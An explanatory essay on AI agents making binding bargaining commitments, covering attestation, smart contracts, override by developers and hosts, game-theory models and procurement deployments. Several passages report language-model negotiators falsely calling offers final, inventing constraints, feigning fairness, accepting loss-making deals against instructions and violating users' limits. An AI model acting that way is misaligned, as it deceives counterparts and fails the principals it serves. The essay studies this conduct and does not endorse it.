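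Letting a counterpart read an agent's code can also reveal too much. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from research on war, one country could avoid an attack by showing inspectors how strong its army is. The inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, so the country keeps them out and war follows. A buyer has a similar problem if her agent's code records that the machine is worth 300 to her. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose private information only to counterparts whose own programs meet agreed conditions. They say current systems cannot reach this degree of transparency, and they use it to find the upper limit of what cooperation could achieve.

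### Attested hardware and tests of the model

A seller can read the buyer's source code without knowing whether the buyer is actually running it. Attested hardware can help. The processor runs the program in a sealed area of memory, calculates a fingerprint of it, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The seller compares this fingerprint with that of the code he has read. If the buyer wants to keep the code private, an auditor can read it and make the comparison instead. A match shows that a genuine chip has loaded that program.

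It does not show that the buyer will leave the machine switched on, or that she has no second agent on another computer. The seller also has to trust the manufacturer. The buyer, or the company that hosts her agent, has physical access to the chip and may be able to extract its key and use it to sign a fingerprint for a program that isn't running.

Attestation also identifies a language model without explaining what it will do, and trained models are hard to interpret. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. If it succeeded completely, the seller could learn whether any argument would persuade the buyer's agent to pay more. For now, he could run a copy of the model through thousands of practice negotiations, though the results would not establish how it will behave in the next one. Such testing would also let him search for arguments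 that make the agent concede, so a buyer who allows it may weaken the position she wants to prove.

A fixed price limit avoids most of these difficulties. The software check that rejects every price above 210 takes a few lines of ordinary code, and the seller can confirm, without understanding the model, that no purchase bypasses it. A promise to refuse "unfair" offers is much harder to verify, because the model has to judge what is unfair. The easiest positions to prove are therefore the crudest, and the agent cannot adapt them if the buyer has misjudged the seller.

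### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. The program can hold money, and anyone can read its code. Its author cannot alter it after publishing it unless she built in a way to do so. It could therefore hold the deposit that a buyer would lose by paying more than 210.

Mathias Hall-Andersen and Nikolaj Schwartzbach modelled this in *Game Theory on the Blockchain* (2021). Their players can publish contracts before a game begins, and each contract removes some of its owner's later moves. In the machine example, the buyer's contract might remove every purchase above 210. If only she has a contract, the seller can take 10 or nothing. The result is the same as in a Stackelberg game, the standard economic model in which a follower sees a leader's move before making its own.

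If the seller can publish a contract too, the buyer can make hers depend on his. She might offer 210 but commit to refusing all trade if he publishes a contract that commits him to a higher price. His best response is then to publish nothing and accept. Being able to respond to later contracts strengthens whoever publishes first. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also proved that finding the equilibrium of such a game is, in general, computationally intractable. Firms that used many interacting contracts might therefore be unable to predict what they had committed to.

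Schwartzbach and Daji Landis later examined how a bidder could attack an auction this way, in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023). Several identical items are for sale, and the attacker publishes a strategy that secures one of them for free. The other bidders enter a lottery for the remaining items, which are also free, because a chance of a free item is worth more to them than buying one for close to its value. The auctioneer, who has made no commitment, loses most of the revenue. This is a mathematical result, not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack. It holds only if there are not too many bidders for the items and most of them value the items similarly.

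A smart contract proves only what its code will do with the money it holds. To penalise a private sale, it would need data on the sale from an outside source, and the seller could try to influence whoever runs that source. Some contracts also let their author replace the code using a key. A seller needs more skill to check for these weaknesses than to ask to see a signed letter from the board.

The people who maintain a blockchain can override its contracts too. In 2016, after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO, most of the Ethereum network adopted a new version of its record that let investors recover their money. They did this because the theft was enormous, and they would be very unlikely to do it for a machine. The law may provide another override, since the EU's Data Act required certain smart contracts to be stoppable.

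### Who can still stop a hosted agent

Most customers use an AI model that runs on someone else's computers, which leaves several parties with an override.

| Who holds the override | How they could use it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Change the limit, stop the agent or buy the machine herself | A penalty for conceding that she cannot avoid |
| Model's developer | Withdraw the model or close the customer's account | A copy of the model that the principal runs herself |
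| Cloud host | Shut down the server or suspend the account | Computers that the principal owns |
| Court | Order any of the others to act | Nothing within the law |

Developers do use this power. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the programming-tool company's access to its models, and proposed November 12 as the date. If a firm in Cursor's position had bound an agent built on one of these models to hold out until December, the agent would stop working in November, whatever the firm had promised its counterparts. New rules can have a similar effect. The *South China Morning Post* reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable humanlike custom agents ahead of Chinese rules on human-like AI services.

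A customer therefore cannot make a hosted agent strictly irrevocable. This may hardly matter for a sale that closes on Friday. The seller has no influence over the developer, and no developer will withdraw a model to help him get a better price. If the agent did stop, the decision would return to the buyer, who might still refuse. Her own power to override the agent matters far more, because she would still rather pay 250 than lose the machine. Outsiders' power to stop the agent becomes important when a commitment has to last for years, or when the other side is a government that can put pressure on a developer or host.

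A host could help the buyer commit by selling a locked mode, in which she cannot change her agent's limit before a deadline, and confirming the lock to the seller. The seller might trust the host's word more than hers, because a host with thousands of customers would damage its whole business by releasing one of them for a bribe. The host would also need to hold a deposit to stop her from buying the machine herself. Such a service remains a conjecture.

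### Whether owners will want to run their own agents

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A firm that runs one on its own computers no longer depends on a developer or a cloud host. Enough fear of losing access to an agent in the middle of a negotiation could create demand for such models.

However, self-hosting makes the most important override, the buyer's own, easier. A buyer who owns the computer has full control of the agent, and the seller knows this. To persuade him that the agent won't back down, she would have to give up that control through attested hardware, a deposit in a smart contract, or an independent custodian for the machine. A hosted agent may therefore be more believable than a self-hosted one, even though more people can stop it.

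Principals probably have the most reason to run their own agents if they fear outside interference and can make their commitments credible in other ways. A large company could rely on its record in earlier negotiations. A state could point to a law or a military command structure, and it would not leave an automated nuclear launch system on a commercial server anyway. An ordinary buyer would gain little bargaining power from running her own agent.

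This demand is still conjectural. Firms have more ordinary reasons to choose open-weight models, such as privacy, cost and the risk of a notice like the one Cursor received, so widespread use would not show that they want to make bargaining commitments they cannot revoke. Firms paying for a way to prove that they cannot change their own agents' instructions would be better evidence.

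## What a stubborn agent costs its owner

The buyer who locked her agent at 220 knew the seller would sell the machine for 200, so she could be sure her limit left room for a deal. Buyers often don't know the seller's lowest price. If that price is 240, a limit of 220 prevents a sale that would have given the two of them 60 to share.

### A fixed price and an unknown cost

Suppose a buyer values a spare part at 100. The seller's cost, which is also his reservation price, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only he knows it. The buyer's agent makes one offer that nobody can change. At a price p, the seller accepts if his cost is below p, which happens with probability p/100, and the buyer then gains 100 − p. Her average gain is

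p(100 − p)/100,

which is highest at p = 50. She gains 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, so she averages 25.

Two flexible agents that knew the cost and split the surplus evenly would do just as well for the buyer. If the cost was 30, they would trade at 65 and each side would gain 35. Every sale would go through, and the surplus would average 50 across all possible costs, so each side would average 25. The fixed price prevents every sale with a cost above 50, although each would have benefited both sides. These are half of all sales and contain a quarter of the total surplus. The seller bears the whole loss, as his average gain falls from 25 to 12.5.

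So under this much uncertainty, being able to make a final offer earns the buyer no more than an even split would. That ability is worth much more if she can guess the cost better. In the table, the cost averages 50 in every row, so an even split would always earn her 25.

| Seller's cost | Best fixed price | Sales lost | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 50 | None | 50 |
| 40 to 60 | 60 | None | 40 |
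| 25 to 75 | 62.5 | 25% | 28 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50% | 25 |

But a buyer who fears exploitation expects less than an even split. If she thinks sellers will outmanoeuvre a flexible agent and leave it a fifth of the surplus, she expects an average gain of only 10. The fixed price raises that to 25, even though it loses half the sales. The seller's average gain falls from 40 to 12.5, and their combined gain falls from 50 to 37.5. She has no reason to count his loss, so in this example she prefers the fixed price whenever she expects a flexible agent to get less than half the surplus.

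### When circumstances change or the agent is wrong

A lock also stops the owner from using anything she learns later. Suppose her agent makes a binding offer of 50, and the part then turns out to be worth either 180 or 20 to her, with equal probability. Half of all sellers accept in either case. She gains 130 per purchase if the value has risen and loses 30 if it has fallen, so her average is still 25. A flexible agent that split the surplus evenly after the change would average 33, because it could pay more when the value had risen and refuse to overpay when it had fallen. If it got only a fifth of the surplus, it would average about 13, so a buyer in a weak enough bargaining position would still choose the lock.

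The buyer can recover most of the difference by keeping the right to cancel the purchase. She averages 32.5 if the lock only prevents her agent from paying more than 50. Keeping this right does not weaken her position, because the seller gains nothing by driving her away. He could exploit it only if it let her pay more, so she must be unable to cancel and then return with a higher limit.

A stubborn agent's mistakes are harder to contain. A language model may misread its owner's instructions. If she authorises 50 per part and the agent reads this as the price for a box of ten, it offers 5 per part. Only one seller in twenty accepts, and she gains 4.75 on average. If it instead reads the instruction as permission to go 50 above her valuation of 100, it offers 150, every seller accepts, and she loses 50 each time. If her alternative is a flexible agent that gains her 10 on average and whose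 mistakes she can correct before they do harm, the stubborn agent is worth using only if the chance of the second misreading is below 20%.

A firm that runs a thousand copies of the agent would repeat the mistake in every negotiation. Software can lose money faster than people can react, even when they are free to stop it, as the trading firm Knight Capital learned in 2012. The owner of an irrevocable agent could see the losses and still have to wait for the lock to expire.

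### Locks that may fail

These examples assume the lock holds. But a court might release the buyer, or backing down might harm her less than she expected. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) presents the first formal model of bargainers who try to bind themselves without knowing whether they will succeed.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) sets out a slightly simplified version. Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns its cost of backing down. With probability q, that cost exceeds the whole surplus, so the side is stuck with its demand. Otherwise, backing down is free. Each side then either holds firm or accepts the other's offer. If both hold firm, they get nothing. If both accept, each receives what the other offered plus half of what remains.

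For any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the talks fail with probability q², the chance that both sides are stuck. If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. An even split isn't stable. Suppose the surplus is 100, q is 20%, and both sides plan to ask for 50. If the buyer asks for 65 instead, a seller who is free to back down does better to accept. Holding out would earn him at most 40 on average, while accepting would earn him 41 if the buyer also gives in when she can. If she never gives in, he gets 35 by accepting and nothing by holding out. The buyer therefore averages about 55 by asking for 65 and backing down whenever she is free to. The seller has the same incentive to ask for more than 50.

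A lock that will probably fail can still tempt its owner to demand too much. The danger is small if both locks are weak. At q = 20%, the talks would fail 4% of the time, compared with 81% at q = 90%. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, finds that outcomes approach a standard bargaining compromise as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion in 2008. In their model, each side can wait, or it can try to commit to a demand before the talks at little or no cost. Whether an attempt succeeds depends only on chance. As long as success is not certain, both sides try to commit to taking the entire surplus.

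Suppose a buyer and a seller can each try to commit to taking all of 100. Each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and they split the money evenly if neither is committed. If only the seller tries, the buyer gets 50 when the seller's attempt fails, for an average of 5. If she tries too, she gets 100 when only her attempt succeeds and 50 when both fail, for an average of 9.5. She therefore tries, although each side would have received 50 if both had waited. If the seller's attempt were certain to succeed, she would gain nothing by trying, and even a small cost of trying would persuade her to wait.

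The small chance that one side's commitment will fail therefore gives the other side a reason to commit too. In the earlier game, where owners chose between flexible and committed agents, the best reply to a stubborn opponent was to give way. An owner whose commitment is very reliable but imperfect may now provoke the rival commitment she hoped to prevent. Perfect reliability would not fully solve the problem, because when attempts to commit never fail, the model allows an outcome with a high probability of conflict as well as outcomes in which one side takes everything.

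When more than two parties negotiate, the voting rule matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines groups whose members can declare that they will reject any proposal below a chosen threshold. When a deal needs everyone's consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. An owner should therefore be most wary of committing an agent to a fixed threshold when it bargains in a large group that requires unanimity.

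### Locks with a price

In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), each side commits to a share but can later accept less by paying a cost that both sides know. The parties settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which takes those costs into account. Under certain assumptions there is a unique equilibrium, in which a party's share rises with its own marginal cost of backing down, the extra cost of each further unit it concedes.

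The simplest case has a constant penalty for every unit conceded. If the buyer's penalty is b and the seller's is s, the buyer's share of the surplus is

(1 + b)/(2 + b + s).

With no penalties, each side gets half the surplus. If only the buyer must pay a penalty of 1 for every unit she concedes, she gets two-thirds. If her penalty is 4 per unit, she gets five-sixths. She never pays the penalty in equilibrium, because the two sides choose compatible demands. If both sides adopt a penalty of 4, they split the surplus evenly again.

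A principal in this model can gain bargaining power without making her agent irrevocable, and raising the penalty brings smaller and smaller gains. But the model partly assumes that the two sides will agree, since the Nash solution selects an agreement whenever one remains worthwhile for both. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes a more general pattern in the theory, in which the outcome is efficient if bargainers choose whether to back down and everyone knows the penalty for doing so. Commitment then typically affects only who gets what.

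Dutta shows why choosing to back down differs from leaving it to chance. In his model, the cost of backing down can be anything from zero to more than the whole surplus, and both sides learn their costs almost exactly before deciding whether to give in. A greedy demand leaves the other side less to gain by conceding and so makes it more likely to hold firm. As a result, demanding everything can no longer be an equilibrium. Impasse disappears if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be at least as high as under a uniform distribution. But it remains possible when the cost can only be zero or prohibitive, even if both sides can see which it is.

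Dutta uses the Indian activist Anna Hazare's campaign for an anti-corruption bill to illustrate costs of backing down that become visible during a dispute. When Hazare and the government made their demands, neither could be sure how the public would react. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare would lose credibility with a huge number of supporters if he retreated, while the government had less to lose, and the government backed down. Unlike a hidden switch between "free" and "locked", a published schedule of penalties could make an AI agent's costs of backing down visible from the start.

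### Delay and the value of seeming locked

A flexible agent may also pretend to be locked. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) assumes that each bargainer has some chance of being obstinate, always demanding the same share and refusing anything less. Flexible bargainers can imitate obstinate ones. Both sides lose from delay, and the result is a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give in.

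Suppose both sides demand 80 out of 100, one agent in twenty will never concede, and each day of delay costs 3% of a deal's value. A flexible agent can concede and take 20. Waiting another day costs it about 0.6, and it gains an extra 60 if the other side concedes, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that happening that day is at least 1%. In equilibrium the chance is exactly 1%. The contest can last for about 300 days, by which time every flexible agent has conceded.

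Each flexible agent expects only 20 from this, the same as if it had conceded immediately, and delay destroys more than 60 of the surplus of 100. The talks fail permanently only when both agents are obstinate, which happens in one case out of 400, so counting failed negotiations would miss almost all of the damage. Raising the loss from delay to 6% a day would not reduce the damage, because flexible agents would give in twice as fast but still lose the same amount.

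A reputation for obstinacy helps when only one side has it. If sellers believe that 20% of buyers' agents are obstinate, while only 5% of sellers' agents are, there is a 75% chance that the seller concedes at once. A buyer with a flexible agent then has an expected payoff of 65. She would do slightly worse with an obstinate agent, because it could not give in at the end if the seller's agent were obstinate too. In this model, the owner does best with a flexible agent that the other side believes might be obstinate.

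Abreu and Gul also find that if agents can imitate a wide range of demands, delay vanishes as truly obstinate agents become very rare, and the more patient side gets the larger share. Temporary locks can still lead to a war of attrition, as in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), where commitments lapse at random and negotiators can then make new ones.

### What people do with the power to commit

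People in the laboratory have been less aggressive than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros. A proposer made a final offer, and if it failed, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing. In some sessions the responder could first announce an irrevocable minimum. A purely selfish responder should have claimed 10 euros, leaving the proposer no better off than with no deal, but no responder did. The minimums averaged about 6.4 euros, and the most common was an even split of 6.

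When both sides could commit, proposers also tended to claim half, although in theory they had no reason to commit at all. In the later rounds, almost every negotiation with commitments succeeded, while a significant number still failed in the ordinary game without them. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity are the best explanations. An AI agent instructed to maximise its owner's gain might have neither motive. The stakes were also small, and every commitment was certain to hold.

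Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders choose the penalty for accepting less than their stated minimum. Fewer than 40% chose one high enough to make the commitment fully credible, although proposers were more likely to offer more when responders did so. Most responders therefore left themselves able to back down, even though full commitment would probably have improved their offers. A further test, in which responders learned the proposer's own minimum, suggested that they were not doing this to leave more room for a deal.

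### When an owner should pay to keep an exit

A penalty has to be large enough to deter ordinary concessions and small enough for the owner to pay in an emergency. In the spare-part example, a seller who refuses 50 reveals that his cost is above 50, so the buyer would gain less than 50 by conceding. A penalty of 50 removes that temptation, and the seller then has no more reason to wait than if nobody could release the agent. But the buyer could still pay 50 to stop an agent that had misread its limit and was about to lose 50 on each of a thousand purchases.

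A commitment that the owner can revoke for a penalty is better than one she can't revoke at all if an error or a change in circumstances could make her lose much more than she could gain by giving in. This is most likely when she runs many copies of an agent, binds it for a long time, or knows little about the other side. The other side must be able to verify the penalty, and the owner must be unable to avoid it.

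When both sides have locked their agents, only a cheaper exit can save the sale. If the buyer of the machine is locked at 220 and the seller at 280, either would gain 20 by conceding, so neither would pay a penalty above 20. A penalty of 15 could save the sale, but if only the buyer has such an exit, the seller can hold out for 280. The exit is safer when both sides face the same penalty, as in the symmetric case of Muthoo's model.

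Full irrevocability makes most sense when the negotiation is short, the owner knows the surplus well, and she can prove that her agent is locked before the other side commits. It may also be her only credible option if she would gain more by conceding than she would lose from any penalty she could afford. A buyer of spare parts can easily deposit 50, but a company negotiating a merger may not be able to put up a deposit as large as its gain from the deal.

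## Procurement

Some large companies already let software negotiate and close purchasing deals with other firms. Walmart, the best-known example, uses AI agents from the start-up Pactum. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that it uses them at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts.

### What buyers hand to software

Companies first used AI negotiators for contracts that nobody had time to negotiate. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a study of dozens of organisations, notes that major suppliers are typically 20% of a company's suppliers but account for 80% of its procurement budget. Buyers generally offered the remaining "tail-end" suppliers non-negotiable standard terms. Walmart first used its chatbot to renegotiate these suppliers' contracts in one country, then extended it to mid-sized suppliers and other countries.

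Before talks begin, Pactum's staff ask the customer for its targets on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, the trade-offs it would accept, and its red lines (Kahn, 2021, *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*). The chatbot then asks questions that reveal the supplier's preferences, and looks for the terms worth most to the customer that also give the supplier a satisfactory deal.

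Deals often involve more than price. A buyer might pay earlier in exchange for a discount, or promise 60 days' notice before ending a contract. If early payment is worth 3 to the supplier and costs the buyer 1, the trade adds 2 to the surplus. An agent with a firm price limit can still find trades like this, unlike the buyer and seller of the machine, who had only the price to discuss.

*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) distinguishes systems that only assist a human negotiator, those that adjust terms within set limits while people keep the critical decisions, and those that handle the whole negotiation. Walmart uses full autonomy for replenishment terms on frequently purchased, low-margin goods, and the software closes deals without human approval. Other companies leave more to people. At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement.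 Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used partly autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts.

### Firm limits that people can still change

According to Pactum's *What Are Agentic Negotiations in Procurement?* (2026), the customer's procurement team sets acceptable price ranges, payment terms and category rules in advance. The agents close deals only within those limits and escalate everything else to a human buyer. The limits are revocable, because the customer can widen the range at any time or have a member of staff take over and accept the supplier's terms. Maersk's human approval step lets staff override the agent at the end of every negotiation. The resulting contracts are binding, as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) points out, but they bind the parties to a deal they have made, not to a bargaining position.

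An agent that escalates to a person should be easy to outwait, because the supplier can hold out until that person steps in. But for a small contract, the person's time may cost more than the concession. Suppose a supplier wants 300 more than the agent is authorized to pay, and reviewing the case would take 400 worth of staff time. The customer then does better to let the negotiation fail, even if it would have paid the 300. The supplier can therefore believe the agent's limit, even though the customer could change it.

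This kind of firmness disappears as contracts grow. When 30,000 is at stake, the same review is well worth its cost of 400, and the supplier can expect a call. So bounded agents are least believable in large deals, where a bargaining advantage would be worth most, and most believable in the small deals where companies first used them.

Pactum also had a commercial reason not to make its agents too stubborn. Kahn reported in 2021 that Pactum charged customers $120,000 a year plus either a quarter of the first year's gains, minus the annual fee, or between $600 and $6,500 for each successful negotiation. Under either plan, Pactum earned nothing extra from an impasse.

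### What the savings figures measure

Most published savings figures come from Pactum or its customers. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeats one of them, an average saving of 3% in Walmart's simultaneous negotiations with 2,000 suppliers.

| Reported gain | What it covers | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% to 6.8% | Each supplier deal at a large customer such as Walmart | Pactum's co-founder, to Kahn |
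| 3% on average | Walmart's negotiations with 2,000 suppliers | Pactum, as repeated by Fox Business |
| 7% to 10% on average | Walmart's chatbot negotiations | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Up to 15% | Spending that nobody had managed before | Pactum |

These figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods and types of spending, and some are inconsistent. Pactum gives the last figure as 15% in one part of its page and 14% in another. Fox Business reports that about 75% of Walmart's suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person, while Pactum says 85% did.

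The savings also don't show that firmness works. Many of these suppliers had never negotiated with Walmart, so much of the gain could have come from negotiating at all. To isolate the effect of a firm limit, a company would have to randomly assign suppliers to agents with either strict or loose limits.

Closing rates would be better evidence of stubbornness than the figures companies often advertise. Pactum reports 80% "supplier engagement" at the manufacturer Honeywell, which has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations, but a supplier can engage with an agent without signing anything. When a renegotiation fails, the old contract often stays in force, so the parties keep trading but lose the possible improvement. An agent that was too stubborn could lose many such improvements without anyone noticing.

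### Nine language models and a supply contract

The lost surplus is easier to measure in laboratory negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller could make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether average demand would be 80 units or 40. The agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and earned nothing if they failed to agree. Liang and Xu compared the results with a game-theoretic equilibrium in which fully rational bargainers settle after 1.25 rounds on average.

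In the main experiment, each model negotiated against a copy of itself. Agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the 2,160 negotiations.

| Models | Agreement | Average rounds | Negotiations ending in a loss-making deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest from each company | 100% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 96.8% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

Before losses from delay are counted, the agents captured 95.4% of the greatest possible surplus. Each extra round in this experiment reduced the value of a deal, and the agents took 2.98 rounds on average. Liang and Xu put the loss from delay at 21% to 34% of that maximum, depending on how impatient the agents were. Adding poor contract terms and failed talks brings the total loss to between 25% and 39%. Counting only failed negotiations would miss most of this loss, as in Abreu and Gul's war of attrition.

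That loss is the result of a stress test, though, not an estimate of what a company would lose. A round between two language models takes seconds, but delay becomes expensive when people have to review or approve each offer, or when the buyer urgently needs the goods.

The weakest models were more likely to give away too much than to hold out for too long. Nearly one in five of their negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, although they were instructed to reject such contracts. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was 36%. Liang and Xu therefore recommend using separate software to check that every deal a weak model makes is profitable. Such a check would also make the agent harder to pressure into concessions, as would a spending cap meant to prevent fraud.

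Some results suggest that holding out increases earnings. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 negotiated against the weaker GPT-5-mini, it took 0.43 rounds longer to settle as a seller than GPT-5-mini did. It earned $931 on average, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 was also the better negotiator in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

The agents rarely pretended to be locked. Another language model labeled each turn by comparing the agents' public messages with their private reasoning. By these labels, the agents falsely called an offer final in 0.7% of turns, invented a constraint in 9.4%, and appealed to fairness while reasoning only about their own gain in 56.5%. No human checked the labels, so these figures are rough estimates.

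The choice of provider mattered too. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers took 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu expect these figures to change with new versions. They gave every agent the same type of prompt, but a company could tell its own agent to be tougher.

### Acting more patient than the principal

A principal can make an agent tougher by telling it that delay reduces a deal's value less than it really does. In the experiment, each agent's instructions contained a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that remains after one round of delay. If the deal takes one round longer, a gain of 100 is worth 90 at a factor of 0.9 and 70 at a factor of 0.7. A principal whose true factor is 0.7 can write 0.9 in the prompt, and the agent will bargain as if it had more time.

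Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers shows why this should help. Let b be the buyer's discount factor and s the seller's. If the seller makes the first offer and both sides know the surplus, the seller's share is

(1 − b)/(1 − bs).

If the buyer's discount factor, b, is 0.9, a seller with a factor of 0.7 gets 27% of the surplus, and one with a factor of 0.9 gets 53%. In the model the first offer is accepted, so a seller who could convincingly pretend to be patient would never have to wait.

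Liang and Xu tested this by setting one agent's prompted factor to 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 and keeping its counterpart's at 0.9. They calculated what the principal would have earned given its true cost of delay. The table shows the number of models for which each approach gave the best average result.

| True cost of delay | Role | Overstate patience | Tell the truth | Understate patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
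| Low (0.9) | Seller | Not tested | 9 | 0 |
| Low (0.9) | Buyer | Not tested | 4 | 5 |
| Moderate (0.7) | Seller | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate (0.7) | Buyer | 3 | 4 | 2 |

When delay moderately reduced the value of a deal, seven of the nine seller models did best if they acted more patient than their principals. When delay reduced it only slightly, at a discount factor of 0.9, no seller model gained on average by misstating its principal's patience. But 0.9 was the highest value tested, so the second result shows only that understating patience did not help. A principal whose true discount factor is 0.9 might still gain by stating 0.99.

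Five of the nine buyer models earned more by appearing less patient when the penalty for delay was small, which Rubinstein's formula does not predict. The largest gains, 278 for GPT-4o-mini and 234 for GPT-5-mini, were substantial compared with the average maximum surplus of about 1,560. Depending on the model, the gain came from more agreements, better terms or shorter talks. Telling an agent to be tougher can therefore lower its earnings if it handles long negotiations badly.

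These gains are probably overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, whereas a principal would have to choose a setting before the negotiation. Four features of the experiment together explained only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

More importantly, each agent's instructions stated the other side's discount factor as fact. A real buyer usually cannot see the supplier's prompt, so the buyer has no reason to give way in advance, just as it would have none if a human delegate had secret instructions. The supplier's agent may still gain by actually waiting longer.

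Liang and Xu also did not test what happens when both principals choose their prompts strategically. If two principals with true discount factors of 0.7 both write 0.9, neither gains an advantage over the other in Rubinstein's model, but their agents may take longer to reach a deal. The agents averaged 3.39 rounds when both factors were 0.9, compared with 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. For a principal with a true factor of 0.7, a deal in the third round is worth 49% of the same deal in the first. Mutual bluffing could therefore leave both principals worse off, although nobody has measured this.

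Commercial systems such as Pactum's don't put a discount factor in the prompt. When Liang and Xu removed the discount factor in a further test, the average number of rounds rose from 3.39 to 4.02, but the undiscounted surplus barely changed. Whether a company specifies a discount factor or tells its agent to take its time, the agent is tough but not committed, because the company can rewrite the prompt.

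### When an agent should walk away

High agreement rates can be misleading. In Liang and Xu's experiment, a profitable deal was always possible and neither side could trade with anyone else. In practice, a purchasing agent also meets suppliers whose costs exceed what its principal would pay, and it should end those talks without a deal.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that includes both situations. Each of 13 AI agents was given a reservation price and bargained over a single price in 1,800 simulated negotiations. The counterpart was a program whose hidden limit, urgency and attitude the researchers controlled. In some negotiations, no price suited both sides, so an agent that kept to its limit had to walk away. Some counterparts used hardball tactics and pressured the agent in their messages.

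The test scores negotiations where a deal is possible separately from those where none is. Where a deal is possible, an agent's average share of the surplus equals its agreement rate multiplied by its average share when it agrees. An agent that refuses any share below 80% and closes half of its negotiations therefore averages at least 40%. An agent that always closes and averages 45% might do better. The first agent is certain to beat the second only if it closes more than 56.25% of its negotiations. Where no deal is possible, every agreement counts as a failure.

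Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest models reached nearly every possible deal but differed in how much surplus they captured, how well they judged the counterpart and how reliably they followed the rules. So a company can't tell much from an agent's closing rate about whether the agent can hold to a limit. A company that wants an agent to walk away when it should needs to test it on negotiations where walking away is the right result.

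Such a threshold is ordinary prudence if it equals the principal's true reservation price, but a bargaining tactic if it is lower, as when the buyer who values the machine at 300 locks her agent at 220. TERMS-Bench tests how well an agent bargains within a limit, but not whether a counterpart would yield if shown proof that the limit is fixed. In the MIT competition of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that PYMNTS describes, opponents often walked away from an agent built to win by ruthless tactics.

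### Why large buyers may not need a lock

A buyer with many possible suppliers has a simpler way to make a refusal believable. If another seller offers the same machine for 215, the buyer's true reservation price falls from 300 to 215. The first seller can see that she would rather buy elsewhere than pay 220.

Electronic auctions make this threat explicit. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Walmart has had up to 150 suppliers bidding at once, with several rounds finished in about two hours. The company also negotiates with thousands of small suppliers. If one refuses to lower its price, Walmart loses little, while the supplier might lose its largest customer.

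Maersk gets results by hiding its price targets rather than publicly committing to them. Its software asks a supplier for prices, then marks each one green for competitive, amber for nearly competitive or red for uncompetitive. The supplier has a few days to find savings and bid again. Maersk uses this method even when only one viable supplier exists. Because the target stays hidden, Maersk can raise it without anyone knowing, and the supplier still has a reason to improve its offer.

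Maersk, Walmart and the Scottish biscuit maker Walker's Shortbread commit not to negotiate after an auction ends, even if the losing incumbent offers a large discount. Accepting the discount would save money once, but suppliers would then hold back their best prices in future auctions, and new bidders would stop believing they could win. The companies could abandon this rule at any time, so they will keep it only if they value good bids in future auctions more than the immediate saving.

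### What a small supplier could gain

A supplier that receives standard terms from a much larger customer has more reason to fear exploitation, and its agent may also be worse. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable. The agents also sometimes violated their users' limits. A minimum price enforced outside the language model would protect a small supplier from both problems.

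Making that minimum irrevocable could help it further, but only within a narrow range. Suppose the supplier's cost is 90 and the customer could buy the same part elsewhere for 97, leaving a surplus of 7. If the customer demands 91, the supplier could lock its agent at 93.50, a fair floor that splits the surplus evenly, or even at 96. At 98 it would lose the order. A lock can only help a supplier capture more of its existing advantage over its best competitor. Suppliers of standard goods would therefore gain almost nothing, while the maker of a component that the customer cannot easily replace might gain a lot.

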